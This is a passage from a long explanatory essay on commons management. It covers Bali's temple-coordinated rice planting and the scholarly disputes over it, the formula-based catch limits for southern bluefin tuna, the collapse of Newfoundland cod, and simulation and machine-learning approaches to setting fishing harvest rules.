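The table also limits what can be concluded about planning from the model. One schedule for everyone is disastrous, but a planner who knew the formula could do slightly better than the farmers by drawing four large blocks, because the farmers' irregular patches have longer borders for pests to cross. The simulated farmers' advantage is that they come close to the planner's result without anyone knowing the formula. The model also cannot reproduce everything that went wrong in the 1970s, because its farmers choose when to plant but not how often.

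Bali's geography helps too. Groundwater refills the rivers a kilometer or two below each group of weirs, so farmers can manage most of their effects on one another by meeting face to face. On a desert river, taking water upstream can hurt people who live too far downstream to attend such a meeting.

### Kings, pesticides and the missing politics

Neither model includes kings, landlords or taxes. The anthropologist Stefan Helmreich objected in *Digitizing "Development"* (1999) that the earlier model makes the temple networks look like a product of nature and leaves out colonial rule, the state and political conflict among the Balinese.

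Historians of Bali have emphasized the role of kings in irrigation. Schulte Nordholt (2010), in *Dams and Dynasty, and the Colonial Transformation of Balinese Irrigation Management*, draws on archives and fieldwork in the former kingdom of Mengwi to argue that large-scale irrigation depended largely on ruling dynasties. Hauser-Schäublin (2011), in *Land Donations and the Gift of Water*, describes rulers who founded subaks to open up new land, and who could dry out an enemy's fields downstream or flood them by breaking a dam. She also finds that the great temple at Batur was a major landowner, and that peasants owed it part of their harvest. When upstream subaks took too much water, those downstream often asked the king to step in, and he would issue a written schedule.

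Lansing replies that the rulers mostly collected taxes. He cites a missionary who lived in Bali from 1866 to 1875. The missionary described those taxes and many irrigation works that farmers had begun themselves, but no royal management of water in the southern kingdoms. In her *Comment on Lansing/de Vet's paper* (2012), Hauser-Schäublin accuses Lansing of picking sources that suit his theory and says he has not answered that charge.

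The dispute matters more for claims about self-government than for the trade-off between pests and water, which exists whoever sets the calendar. If Hauser-Schäublin is right about the written schedules, Bali is a poor example of farmers managing without a central authority. It would still be an example of a central authority that left ordinary planting to the subaks and dealt with disputes they could not settle.

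Andrew Vayda and Daniel Falvo also questioned whether the loss of synchronized planting caused the pest outbreaks. Pesticides also kill the insects that eat pests, and Vayda noted that the two main insect pests of the Green Revolution years had been much less of a threat before then. Studies on Java add to the doubt. One found more leafhoppers in synchronized plots by the second generation. Lansing answers that those plots were only 10 meters square, far too small to starve the pests, and that his own surveys in Bali in the 1990s found fewer pests of every kind where subaks planted together. He accepts that pesticides killed predators. Pesticides and the loss of synchronized planting probably both contributed, and the history alone isn't enough to separate their effects.

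### Scott's argument about practical knowledge

The political scientist James Scott gave the best-known general account of failures like this one in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). He argued that officials simplify whatever they govern so that they can count, tax and direct it, and in doing so leave out much of what makes it work. German foresters, for example, replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single kind of tree, which were easier to measure and cut. The first generation grew well on soil that the old forest had built up, but the second grew much worse.

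Scott used the Greek word *mētis* for the knowledge that such schemes leave out, the practical skill that people learn by doing a job in a particular place and often cannot write down. He thought the worst disasters combined a simplified picture of society with excessive faith in planning, a state willing to use force, and a population too weak to resist. He did not reject science or claim that every plan fails.

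Much of this fits Bali. Officials could easily count varieties, fertilizer and crops per year, but they missed how one farmer's planting schedule affected another's pests. As in the German forests, the early results were good, which made the mistake harder to notice. But Balinese farmers were strong enough to resist, which may be why the damage lasted years rather than generations.

Bali also complicates the contrast between local knowledge and science. A computer model helped greatly to convince officials that the temples were useful, and Lansing says the bank paid little attention to him until he had one. At least part of what the farmers knew could therefore be written down. Other parts may not have been known to anyone. If the simulations are right, a good pattern of schedules can emerge from farmers copying successful neighbors, even if no single farmer can describe or explain it.

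### Can AI take in what users know?

A defender of central planning could reply to Scott that planners used to ignore local knowledge because they had no practical way to collect it. Language models can now turn hours of conversation into something a planner can use.

*La IA verificable permet transformar el diàleg amb els pescadors* (2026), from the Institut de Ciències del Mar, Spain's marine science center in Barcelona, describes a careful use of a language model. Researchers at the institute worked with recordings of two workshops where scientists and representatives of the fishing sector discussed how to make fishing on the northern Costa Brava sustainable by 2040. The model helped turn the transcripts into a single map of causes and effects, with 43 themes and 243 links between them.

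The researchers forbid the model to invent content and require every link to point to a quotation and its timestamp in the recording. The model keeps a list of the names people use for the same thing. It starts each stage afresh from tables that humans have checked, so that early errors do not carry through. The finished map retains concerns that a biologist might have left out, such as whether young people will take up fishing and what role the local fishers' guilds should play. The team then used the map to explore ten scenarios based on questions from local people.

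This improves on a planner's summary because a fisher who disagrees with a link can find the remark it came from and argue that the researchers misread it. But a quotation shows only that somebody made the claim. The scenarios are qualitative, and the institute reports no test of the map against later catches or fish stocks, whereas Lansing and Kremer could compare their model with harvests. The two workshops also recorded only what participants thought to mention on those days. Subak heads meet every month and change their plans when the pests or the rain change, so a planner who wanted to replace them would have to keep asking farmers for new information.

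A tool like this might have helped in Bali by identifying a testable claim, that shared fallow periods starve pests, in what sounded to engineers like a religious complaint. The engineers could still have ignored it. The Spanish researchers give the machine an advisory role, and one of them, Maik Neukirch, says the challenge is not only to listen to fishers but also to show how their contributions enter the final decisions. The map can document what fishers contributed, but it doesn't oblige a fisheries authority to act on it.

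Putting local knowledge into a program also doesn't settle who gets to use the program. Lansing and Kremer demonstrated theirs at the Batur temple to the high priest and two officials from the irrigation project, hoping it would strengthen the farmers' position. Wei and colleagues report that the officials found it useful and agreed to install it in their irrigation offices. The officials reasoned that it was too technical for farmers and that their offices controlled the dams anyway. By 1994 Lansing was working with agricultural officials on a version that farmers could use as well, and one of the first groups to see the prototype was a subak whose rice was full of insects and viruses.

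## Southern bluefin tuna and the formula that recommends its catch limit

The countries that fish for southern bluefin tuna tested their catch-limit formula before using it, whereas researchers tested Bali's planting schedules on a computer only after the government's schedule had failed. The countries spent nine years developing the formula and trying versions of it on simulated fisheries. Since 2011, they have used that formula and then its successor to guide the species' global catch limit.

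Southern bluefin tuna mature slowly and sell for high prices as sashimi, mostly in Japan. According to Mongabay's *Indonesia falls short in bid to increase its share* (2025), catches peaked at about 80,000 tonnes a year in the early 1960s, and overfishing depleted the stock. The Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna (CCSBT) has managed the species across its whole range since 1994. Its members are Australia, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, Taiwan, Indonesia, South Africa and the European Union. They set a total allowable catch, the most that all users together may take in a season, and divide it among themselves.

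The formula is part of a management procedure, which consists of a harvest rule and the data it uses. The members agree on both in advance, after testing the rule in simulation. The first procedure, the Bali Procedure, guided the limits for 2012 to 2020. It relied on an aerial survey of young tuna, which the Commission decided to cancel in 2015 while deciding what research to fund. The scientists then needed a formula that could work with other data. In 2019 the members adopted the Cape Town Procedure, which has guided the limits since 2021.

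### Three ways to count tuna

The Cape Town Procedure uses three kinds of data. The oldest is the catch rate of Japanese longliners, boats that trail long lines of baited hooks. If there are more tuna, a boat should catch more for the same amount of fishing. But crews don't fish at random, so statisticians adjust the catch rate for where and when the boats fished.

Gene tagging estimates the number of two-year-old fish. Researchers aim to take a little tissue from 5,000 young tuna and release them, then take tissue from 10,000 fish in a later harvest and look for matching DNA. If 25 of the 10,000 match, the tagged fish were about 0.25% of their generation, so the generation numbered about two million. Having fewer matches makes the estimate less certain. The estimate for 2023, 2.62 million, is the highest so far but rests on only 14 matches.

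Researchers use close-kin genetics to estimate the size of the adult population. They compare the DNA of young fish with that of adults to find parents and their offspring, and compare young fish with each other to find half-siblings. Relatives turn up more often when the adult population is small, because fewer parents are producing all the young. By 2025, researchers had found 119 parent-offspring pairs in 197 million comparisons and 157 half-sibling pairs in another 130 million.

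### From three measurements to one limit

The formula combines these data into a single number and multiplies the current limit by it. Hillary, Preece and Davies (2025), in *Running the Cape Town Procedure for 2025*, set it out as

new limit = current limit × (1 + C + K) × G

where C comes from the catch rate, K from close-kin genetics and G from gene tagging.

G depends on a five-year average of the number of two-year-old tuna, weighted toward estimates with more matches. G equals 1, meaning no change, when the average is between 1 million and 2.6 million. G falls steeply below that range and rises gently above it. An average of 800,000, which is 20% under the lower bound, would cut the limit by 28%, while an average of 3.25 million, which is 25% over the upper bound, would raise it by only 6%.

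C depends on the four-year average of the catch-rate index. It is zero when the average is between 0.45 and 1.42, and 0.9 × (average ÷ 1.42 − 1) when the average is above 1.42. K is positive if the adult stock is growing faster than a minimum rate and negative if it is growing more slowly.

Any change to the catch limit must also be between 100 and 3,000 tonnes, up or down. The new limit applies for three years.

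In 2025 Hillary and colleagues ran the formula to recommend a limit for 2027 to 2029. The current limit was 20,647 tonnes.

| Input | Latest figure | What would leave the limit unchanged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 1.99 | 0.45 to 1.42 | C = 0.36132 |
| Close-kin genetics | Adults growing slightly faster than the minimum | Growth at the minimum rate | K = 0.00841 |
| Gene tagging | 1.83 million | 1 million to 2.6 million | G = 1 |

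The multiplier was therefore 1.36973, which would have raised the limit by about 7,634 tonnes, to 28,281. The cap reduced the increase to 3,000 tonnes, so the formula recommended 23,647.

Almost all of the increase came from the catch rate. If the catch rate had been in its neutral range, the limit would have gone up by about 174 tonnes. The cap gave some protection against an overestimated catch rate, since the average could have been 17% lower without changing the recommendation. It could not have protected the stock if the catch rate was high for some reason unrelated to the number of fish.

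The cap could be dangerous because it also restrains cuts. If the average number of two-year-olds fell to 500,000, G alone would reduce the limit by nearly two-thirds, but the cap would allow a cut of only 3,000 tonnes for the next three years. People would have to step in to cut the catch further.

Hillary and colleagues explain that the formula reacts less as the adult stock nears its target. The 0.9 in the calculation of C then drops to 0.005. A catch rate as high as 2025's would then raise a limit of 20,647 tonnes by about 41 tonnes, less than the minimum change. The aim is to rebuild the stock quickly and then keep catches steady.

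### Testing formulas on simulated fisheries

The lake with five users shows why a formula needs testing on more than one simulated fishery. Suppose nobody knows whether the fish left in the lake double each month or grow by only 60%. Taking half the stock yields 50 tons a month forever if the fish double, but shrinks the stock by a fifth every month if they grow by 60%. Taking a third yields 33 tons a month and keeps the lake full in both cases. Users who choose this safer rule give up 17 tons a month if the fish double. A simulation can estimate that loss, but the users have to decide whether to accept it in exchange for safety.

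The Commission's scientists do this with much more elaborate models. *Adaptive management for southern bluefin tuna* (Takahashi, Tsuda and Itoh, 2025) reviews how they developed the Cape Town Procedure. They built a computer model of the fish and the fleets, designed several candidate formulas, compared how these performed, and chose one. In each run, the model produces the sort of imperfect data researchers would collect, the candidate formula sets a catch from those data, and the model calculates how many fish are left. The cycle repeats for years of simulated fishing. The scientists vary what they are unsure of, such as how many young fish survive, to find a formula that does well even if some of their assumptions are wrong.

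Governments have to define what counts as success. CCSBT gives two targets for the Cape Town Procedure, both for 2035: a 50% chance of rebuilding the stock to 30% of its original level, and a 70% chance of reaching 20%, which was the Bali Procedure's goal. The scientists adjusted the formula to meet both.

The simulations also include unreported catches. Takahashi and Itoh (2025), in *A check of operating model predictions*, explain that the scientists assumed boats from countries outside the Commission would catch 10% as much as the main longline fleets. For 2024 that was about 1,063 tonnes. Estimates of the real figure averaged between 223 and 632 tonnes a year from 2007 to 2020, so the allowance looks generous. But these boats seem to have been fishing more in recent years, and Takahashi and Itoh want a new estimate.

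Simulation can also show how much a source of data helps. When the Commission was deciding whether to cancel the aerial survey, its scientists tested the Bali Procedure without any measure of young fish. They found that rebuilding would likely take longer and average catches would likely be lower. Most of the fish caught have not yet bred, so a shortage of young fish may not show up among the adults for ten years or more.

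### What the governments kept

The formula only advises, and the members set the limit. Their resolution says the procedure "shall be used to guide" the limit. Since 2021 they have also been free to consider data from the sashimi market and from Australian ranches that fatten young tuna. The Pew Charitable Trusts, an American research and advocacy group, wants the members to adopt the formula's result automatically, because this freedom leaves room for commercial pressure. Pew's Glen Holmes told Mongabay that the members have followed the formula every time so far.

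Members can check the calculation themselves, because the Commission gives them the program and the data. Takahashi and Itoh, who work for Japan's fisheries research agency, ran the program and got the same 23,647 tonnes as Hillary and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. The rules also require a review of the whole procedure every six years, and the next is due in 2027. If members don't like what they find, they can replace the formula, as they have done once.

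People outside the Commission can question its goals too. Spencer Roberts, a marine ecologist in Miami, told Mongabay that stabilizing a top predator at 70% below its historic level was "a sad conservation goal". Simulations cannot refute this objection, because it concerns the goal the governments set for the formula.

The formula doesn't divide the catch among the members either. Before the 2025 meeting, CCSBT's *Total Allowable Catch and its Allocation* (2025) listed shares of about 35.6% each for Australia and Japan and 5.8% for Indonesia, whose waters include spawning grounds. Indonesia's share of the new limit would have been 1,366 tonnes, but it asked for at least 3,000, arguing that the system was unfair to developing countries. Japan replied that shares should mainly reflect each member's past contributions to managing the stock. The members left the shares unchanged, and Indonesia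 said it would be "evaluating its participation" in the Commission. A year later, the members agreed on shares for 2027 to 2029 and amended the resolution that governs them.

Indonesia's compliance record counted against it in that argument. CCSBT (2025) reports that Indonesia exceeded its limits for 2019 and 2020 by a combined 456.6 tonnes, about 22% of its ordinary catch limits for the two years together. Reported catches worldwide still stayed under the total allowable catch because other members caught less than they were entitled to. Indonesia agreed to pay back 91.3 tonnes a year from 2022 to 2026. From 2024 the members also gave it a temporary extra allowance of 130 tonnes a year, which more than made up for the repayment. They could withdraw this allowance if an annual review found that Indonesia was not complying.

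Enforcement depends on the members' own reports, which do not always match other records. South Africa's trade documents implied that it had caught 46% more in 2024 than it reported. Much of the gap may come from the figure the Commission uses to convert the weight of processed fish to whole weight. With a figure based on South Africa's own measurements, the gap shrinks to 8%.

Governments also control the money for collecting data, so they can weaken the formula without rejecting the catch limits it recommends. In 2024 the members cut funding for gene tagging in 2025 and 2026. Preece, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Impacts of changes to the gene-tagging program*, warned that continuing with a reduced program would mean working outside the procedure the Commission had tested. In October 2025 the members restored full funding, but only for 2026.

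### A catch rate that looked too good

Scientists can learn little from simulation tests about conditions that nobody simulated, so each year the Commission's scientific committee looks for what the rules call exceptional circumstances. Preece, Davies and Hillary (2025), in *Evaluation of exceptional circumstances*, describe three steps. The scientists look for anything that differs substantially from the conditions of the tests, such as unusual data, a change in where fleets fish, or catches above the limit. If they find something, they judge how serious it is and then decide whether to recommend a different catch. For data used in the formula, an important check is whether a new figure lies within the range that contained 95% of the simulated results.

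The catch rates had already caused trouble in 2020, when the scientists realized that one unusually high figure came from the way their statistical model handled places and times in which nobody had fished. CCSBT's *Chairman's report of the Thirtieth Meeting of the Extended Scientific Committee* (2025) explains that the Japanese fleet now covers fewer areas and times of year, so the model has to fill larger gaps from fewer observations. The scientists switched to a better model in 2022, but by 2025 it was also predicting high catch rates in places where no boats had fished. Preece and colleagues suggest that crews with larger quotas may also be distorting the catch rates by keeping or targeting more small fish.

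The catch-rate figure for 2024 was the highest since the series began in 1969. Takahashi and Itoh found that it "barely" fell inside the 95% range and saw no reason to declare exceptional circumstances. Preece and colleagues thought it was on the edge of exceptional, or possibly past it, and asked for a further review. In 2025 the committee declared exceptional circumstances because of the changes to gene tagging rather than the catch rate, but it still recommended the full increase.

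The next figure, for 2025, settled the disagreement. CCSBT reports that in 2026 the committee declared this figure an exceptional circumstance. The committee still kept its recommendation of 23,647 tonnes because the catch rate was rising and it judged the risk to the stock low. The members adopted that limit in October 2026.

A rising catch rate is weak support for this decision, because the scientists were unsure whether it reflected the number of fish. Their full stock assessment in 2026 is better evidence, although it also uses catch rates. It estimated fishing pressure at 55% of the level that would produce the largest sustainable catch. It estimated that catch at 32,529 tonnes a year, with a likely range of 26,400 to 39,381. Even the low end is above the new limit, which therefore looks fairly safe. But the formula recommended adding 3,000 tonnes, rather than a couple of hundred, almost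 entirely because of the figures that the scientists doubted.

### How much of the recovery is due to the formula?

The Commission measures the stock by its total reproductive output, in which older fish count for more because they breed more successfully. The 2023 assessment put this at 23% of its original level, and the 2026 assessment put it at 28%. The uncertainty ranges overlap (21% to 29% and 21% to 37%), so the size of the improvement is unclear. The Commission now expects the stock to reach its 30% target by 2028, seven years early. If it does, the members could probably have caught somewhat more and still met the target on time.

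The Commission also says that under the Bali Procedure the stock grew from about 5% of its original size in 2010 to about 20% in 2020. This comparison probably overstates the recovery, because in 2017 the Commission changed how it measures the stock. By the newer measure, reproductive output, the stock doubled from 10% in 2009 to 20% in the 2020 assessment.

The timing also makes it hard to give the formula all the credit. The scientific committee had already called for meaningful cuts in 2006 and 2009, after seeing signs that very few young fish had survived around the turn of the century. Southern bluefin breed best at an average age of about 17, according to Preece and colleagues. A fish that was two years old in 2012, when the first limit based on the formula took effect, was only ten in 2020. Lower catches of adults could have helped sooner, but much of the growth before 2020 probably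 came from fish that were already alive when the formula came into use.

The formula may have done more to protect the recovery than to start it. As the stock grew, the formula gave member governments a reason to raise catches gradually instead of bargaining over the total every year. The limit stayed at 17,647 tonnes from 2018 to 2023, then rose by 3,000 tonnes for 2024 to 2026. Nobody can know what the members would have agreed to without a formula.

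Pacific bluefin tuna is a rough comparison. De Augustinis (2026), in *Pacific bluefin tuna will get some help*, reports that it had fallen to 2.6% of its historic population a decade ago, and recovered substantially under a rebuilding plan before it had a long-term harvest strategy. A depleted stock can evidently recover without a permanent formula if countries limit their catches by other means. In September 2026 the commission for the eastern Pacific agreed on a management procedure that allows slight increases in the catch and reduces it automatically if the stock declines again. Ligaiula (2026), in *WCPFC23 adopts new management rules for Pacific bluefin tuna*, reports that the commission for the western and central Pacific has since adopted an identical procedure, so that both can use it from January 2027.

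Atlantic bluefin has had a management procedure only since 2022, too short a time to tell much about its effect on a long-lived fish. The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas, or ICCAT, uses it to set limits for an eastern and a western stock that mix at sea, and added a yearly check for exceptional circumstances in 2023. The fishing-industry association Europêche reports that in November 2025 the members raised the bluefin limit by nearly 20%, to 48,403 tonnes, the highest figure their scientists had recommended. They agreed on the total and how to divide it only at the last minute, and let several new countries into the fishery.

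## Fishing policies learned by machine and the estimates behind them

The tuna scientists had good reason to be wary of a rising catch rate. Off Newfoundland in the late 1980s, Canadian trawlers kept catching northern cod at a high rate while the stock was shrinking. In 1992, Canada closed the fishery, which had once been the largest cod fishery in the world. Researchers have since used machine learning to look for better harvest rules, but these rules still depend on an estimate of how many fish there are.

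### How the cod estimates went wrong

Government scientists estimated the size of the cod stock partly from research surveys and partly from the catch rates of offshore trawlers. By 1986, the catch rates suggested that the stock had grown since 1983, while the surveys suggested that it had shrunk. Hutchings, Walters and Haedrich describe how the fisheries department responded in *Is scientific inquiry incompatible with government information control?* George Winters, a scientist at the department, argued in an internal paper that it had overestimated the stock since 1977 because it relied too much on trawler catch rates. The department's scientific advisory committee agreed that past estimates had been too high and that boats had been fishing about twice as hard as intended. Then the autumn survey of 1986 found an enormous number of cod. The stock could not have grown so much in one year,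 but the scientists used the figure anyway, and the warnings lost their force.

Trawlers could keep up their catch rates because some dense schools remained. *Spatial and temporal variation in the density of northern cod* reports that the share of survey hauls with less than 100 kg of cod rose from 76% to 97% between 1981 and 1992. Hauls of more than 500 kg stayed at about 1.5% of the total until 1992. Oceans North, a Canadian conservation group, reports in *Twenty-Seven Years After the Cod Collapse, We Still Haven't Learned Our Lesson* (2019) that the fleet was also fishing a smaller area farther south. If a stock halves but the catch rate stays the same, anyone who treats the catch rate as proportional to the stock will think the stock is unchanged. A catch limit meant to allow 18% of the fish to be caught, the target for northern cod, will then allow 36%.

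Inshore fishers, who set traps and gillnets near the coast, had complained for years that trawlers were taking too many cod. In 1986 their association sponsored a review by university researchers, who concluded that the department was underestimating how heavily boats fished the stock. The department dismissed the review as superficial and biased, although its own advisory committee reached much the same conclusion at about the same time. *Temporal changes in harvesting dynamics of Canadian inshore fisheries* (Hutchings and Ferguson, 2000) found that the catch rates fishers reported fell by 40% in traps and 75% in gillnets between 1980 and 1991. Those figures probably understate the decline, because the fishers had switched to smaller mesh and larger traps and left their gear in the water longer.

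Two of the department's scientists, Murphy and Shelton (1997), defended its work in *Commercial Catch Rate Data as an Index of Cod Abundance*. They found that trawler catch rates had followed the stock reasonably well from 1978 to 1988. They blamed the inflated estimate of 1987 mainly on the freak survey, and the poor inshore catches of the mid-1980s on the small numbers of cod born in 1976 and 1977. They estimated that the stock grew between 1980 and 1985, so the inshore fishers may have been right about their own waters but wrong about the stock as a whole. But Murphy and Shelton accepted that trawler catch rates stayed high as the stock declined at the end of the decade, when the department most needed a warning, and that this contributed to the last overestimates.

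Canada was slow to cut its northern cod catch limit after scientists' estimates improved. A Government of Canada background paper says that new calculations led scientists to recommend halving the limit. Oceans North's *Will Northern Cod's Past Also Be Its Future?* (2019) reports that they advised a limit of 125,000 tonnes for both 1989 and 1990. The government allowed 235,000 tonnes in 1989 and about 197,000 in 1990, largely because it feared the effect on jobs. Even these smaller cuts led companies to plan to close five processing plants, according to Fisheries and Oceans Canada.

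The scientists share some of the blame for the delay. They calculated that meeting the usual conservation target in 1991 would require a catch limit of 100,000 tonnes, but advised that the limit did not need to be that low yet. The committee of officials and industry representatives that advised the minister therefore considered only limits between 150,000 and 200,000 tonnes. The minister chose 190,000, and the fishery closed in 1992.

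The department expected the closure to last two years. Its projection required the spawning stock to grow by at least 126% a year, while published research suggested growth of 9% to 19%. Canada did not lift the moratorium until 2024. According to a CBC/Radio-Canada report carried by Saving Seafood, officials had advised the minister against raising quotas or readmitting offshore vessels, while all six of the governing party's MPs from the province pressed for the reopening and a higher limit.

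Researchers broadly agree that decades of overfishing depleted the cod, but they have argued over how much environmental change contributed. Myers, Hutchings and Barrowman (1997), in *Why do fish stocks collapse?*, looked for a shortage of young cod before the collapse and found none, though they would almost certainly have detected a 20% drop. Other scientists had concluded that more cod were dying of natural causes. Myers and Cadigan (1994), in *Was an increase in natural mortality responsible for the collapse*, point out that this conclusion assumed a survey's errors for different age groups were unrelated. The 1986 survey suggests that a survey can be wrong for every age group at once. The department also intervened in the argument in 1995, when it reprimanded a scientist who had told a newspaper that the cause was "simply overfishing".

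### Two standard harvest rules

A constant-escapement rule leaves the same amount of fish in the water every season and lets users catch the rest. A constant-mortality rule lets them catch the same fraction of the stock every season. In the lake with five users, where the remaining fish double each month up to 100 tons, the users could either leave 50 tons or take half:

| Stock (tons) | Catch if they leave 50 | Stock next month | Catch if they take half | Stock next month |
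|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| 80 | 30 | 100 | 40 | 80 |
| 40 | 0 | 80 | 20 | 40 |

Leaving 50 tons restores the lake as fast as possible, but it sometimes means nobody can fish. Taking half always gives people something to catch, but then this lake never recovers. In more realistic models, a depleted stock grows proportionally faster, so it can recover slowly under constant mortality. Many American fisheries use a version of constant mortality with a safety margin, while constant escapement is mostly limited to salmon.

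A bad estimate also affects the catch differently under the two rules. If the lake holds more than 50 tons, each ton of overestimate adds one ton to the catch under the first rule and half a ton under the second.

### Planning for a wrong estimate

Several mathematical studies, beginning in 1979, concluded that uncertainty about how many fish there are should make no difference to the catch or should even increase it, although common sense suggests catching fewer. *Resolving the measurement uncertainty paradox in ecological management* (Memarzadeh and Boettiger, 2018) traces this result to assumptions that made the mathematics easier. The 1979 study assumed that managers measure the stock perfectly before each harvest. A 1986 study allowed for errors in that measurement but assumed that managers know exactly how many fish remain after the harvest.

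In the lake example, the second assumption can raise the catch. Suppose the managers are certain that 50 tons remained last month. They expect 100 tons now, so if a survey finds only 45, they will blame the survey and let people fish. A manager who believed the survey and wanted to leave 50 tons would close the lake. But if last month's 50 tons was also an estimate, the low survey may mean that the estimate was too high.

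Memarzadeh and Boettiger instead used a method from robotics, where machines must act on unreliable sensor readings. The method assigns a probability to every possible stock size and revises those probabilities after each catch and survey. It then chooses the catch with the best expected results over the coming years, allowing for the information that later surveys will bring. Engineers call such a problem a partially observed Markov decision process.

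In one of their examples, four yearly surveys estimate a fish stock at 51, 54, 49 and 51 percent of the most its habitat can support. A rule that leaves 50 percent in the water allows catches of 1, 4, 0 and 1. If the next survey estimates 75, the same rule allows a catch of 25. Someone who remembered the earlier surveys would suspect a mistake. Giving the earlier average of about 51 four times as much weight as the new survey would produce an estimate of (4 × 51 + 75) ÷ 5, or about 56, and a catch of 6.

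Besides averaging the surveys, the full method accounts for the fact that overfishing can wipe out a stock, while a year of fishing too little only costs some income. The effects of overestimates and underestimates therefore do not cancel out, even if the two are equally common.

Memarzadeh and Boettiger ran 100 simulations at each of several levels of survey error. With perfect surveys, constant escapement did as well as the planning method. With a typical error of 15%, constant escapement left fewer fish on average than a cautious constant-mortality rule, and the stock died out in many runs. The planning method kept the stock near its most productive size and produced the highest yield. It did almost as well when it allowed for a 15% error but the surveys were perfect, so overstating the error is much safer than ignoring it. Real errors may be larger, since one analysis that Memarzadeh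 and Boettiger cite found an average of about 36%.

They also compared the rules with the history of two real stocks. As Argentine hake declined, both constant escapement and the planning method would have closed the fishery. When the stock recovered slightly in 1995, constant escapement would have raised the catch at once, while the planning method would have been more cautious. This comparison cannot show how the hake would have fared under either rule, because the recorded stock reflects what boats caught.

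The planning method would probably have discounted the 1986 cod survey, but the trawler catch rates would have been harder to handle. These rates were too high for several years in a row, and combining readings that share a bias makes people more confident in a wrong estimate. In the simulations, by contrast, each year's error was random and unrelated to the last.

### How a program learns a harvest rule

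Planning over every possible stock takes a great deal of computation, even for one species. Reinforcement learning can cope with more complicated fisheries because the program learns by trial and error in a simulation and does not need to solve its equations. The researchers have to specify four things:

- The state is the information that the program receives each year, such as the size of each fish population.
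- The action is its decision, usually the fraction of the stock that boats may catch.
- The reward is the score for that year, such as the weight of the catch.
- The simulated fishery calculates how the fish respond and produces the next year's state.

A neural network, which is a formula with thousands of adjustable numbers, turns the state into an action. The program simulates many years of fishing, and a training algorithm then adjusts the numbers to make actions that led to high total rewards more likely. After many rounds, the researchers stop training and keep the network as a harvest rule, which takes the state of the fishery and gives the amount to catch.

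In *Pretty Darn Good Control*, Montealegre-Mora, Lapeyrolerie and colleagues (2023) trained such a program on two competing fish species and a predator that eats both. Each run could last up to 200 years. The program received the sizes of all three populations, and its reward was the total weight of the catch. If any population fell to about a tenth of its natural size or less, the run ended with a penalty of 100 divided by the year, so a crash in year 10 subtracted 10 points and one in year 100 subtracted 1. Training took at most about an hour on two graphics processors.

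In a simpler test with one species, the program rediscovered constant escapement, which the researchers expected to be the best rule or close to it. With three species but only one of them fished, all the rules did about equally well. When boats fished two species, the learned rule beat both standard rules, even when the growth rate of one species gradually fell by half, a rough imitation of climate change. In that last case, many runs under the standard rules ended early because a population, usually the predator's, crashed. Such crashes were rare under the learned rule because it reduced fishing for the predator's prey when the predator became scarce.

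Some of this advantage probably comes from having more information. Neither standard rule used the number of predators, so a fairer comparison would include a simple rule that did. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues also assumed that managers could count all three species perfectly, the same assumption that caused serious problems for constant escapement.

In the one-species test, the learned rule also sometimes allowed heavy fishing when hardly any fish were left. A real fishery would need the rule to work when stocks are that low. The researchers suspect that the flaw dates from early in training, when a crash was often unavoidable and the program scored more by catching the remaining fish before it happened. Later runs rarely reached such low numbers, so the program had little opportunity to unlearn this.

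### Walleye and the choice of what to maximize

*Using Machine Learning to Inform Harvest Control Rule Design* (Montealegre-Mora, Boettiger and colleagues, 2025) simulates a more realistic fishery and includes survey errors. In Alberta, Canada, managers set catch limits for walleye, a popular freshwater fish, on about 30 lakes and share out the harvest by lottery. In the simulated lake, about one year in forty produces 10 to 30 times the usual number of young.

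The researchers asked whether managers should consider the average weight of the fish as well as the total weight of the stock. Many small fish in a lake can weigh as much in total as a few large ones, and a low average weight is a sign that a big new generation has arrived.

The researchers trained programs for three goals. The first counts every kilogram caught equally. The second favors steady catches by raising each year's catch to the power of 0.6, so two years at 5 tons each score about 5.3, while one year with no catch and one at 10 tons score about 4.0. The third is for trophy fishing and counts only fish more than ten years old.

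They compared the learned rules with constant mortality and with the Canadian government's default rule. The default rule bans fishing below one stock level, allows a fixed rate above a higher level, and increases the rate gradually in between. The table gives average scores over 1,000 simulated years, which are comparable only within a column:

| Harvest rule | Total catch | Steady catch | Trophy fish |
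|---|---|---|---|
| Constant mortality | 237 | 401 | 96 |
| Canada's default rule | 229 | 365 | 91 |
| The default rule with its three settings optimized | 253 | 402 | 89 |
| Learned from total weight | 250 | 402 | 93 |
| Learned from total and average weight | 249 | 391 | 127 |

For total catch and steady catch, the learned rules did no better than a simple rule with well-chosen settings. Adding average fish weight as an input did not help, which surprised the researchers, and it seems to have slightly lowered the score for steady catches. Extra information cannot hurt an ideal rule, so training probably did not find the best one.

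For trophy fishing, using average weight raised the score by about 30% over the best of the other rules. After a large hatch, the learned rule stopped nearly all fishing until the young fish had grown. When that generation was about 10 to 15 years old, the rule let anglers take up to three-quarters of the catchable fish in a year. A rule that used only total weight could not time these changes properly.

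The three goals lead to very different fisheries. The best rules for steady catches took about 12% of the fish every year, while the best rule for trophies alternated between intense fishing and none. People who fish for food would have good reason to object to the trophy rule. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues note that people with a stake in a fishery usually help define its goals, and that their study omitted this step.

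The choice of rule mattered less for total catch. Taking 13% of the stock every year scored only 6% lower than the optimized rule, which banned fishing when the stock was low and took up to 63% of it when it was high. Managers could choose between the two on other grounds, such as how many years without fishing people will tolerate, and lose little of the total catch.

Setting less visible numbers in the reward, such as the penalty for a crash, also involves political choices. In the 2023 study, the constant-mortality rule with the highest score caused a crash in a large share of runs, but its bigger catches outweighed the penalty. Lower fishing rates prevented most crashes but considerably reduced the catch. A heavier penalty would have given a different rule the highest score.

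Memarzadeh and Boettiger's simulations valued a ton of fish at 95% of a ton caught the year before, so a ton caught after 50 years counted for about 8% of a ton caught at the start. Collapses late in the simulations therefore hardly affected the economic score of the cautious constant-mortality rule. If a fisheries agency lets its programmers set numbers like this discount rate, it also lets them decide how much risk of collapse is acceptable.

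### From simulated fish to real ones

All these scores come from simulations, and a program can learn to exploit ways the simulation differs from the real fishery. In the 2023 study, researchers randomly varied the simulation's settings to check that their results did not depend on one lucky choice, but they trained a new program for each altered simulation. They showed that the method works in many simulated fisheries, but not how well a rule trained in one works in another.

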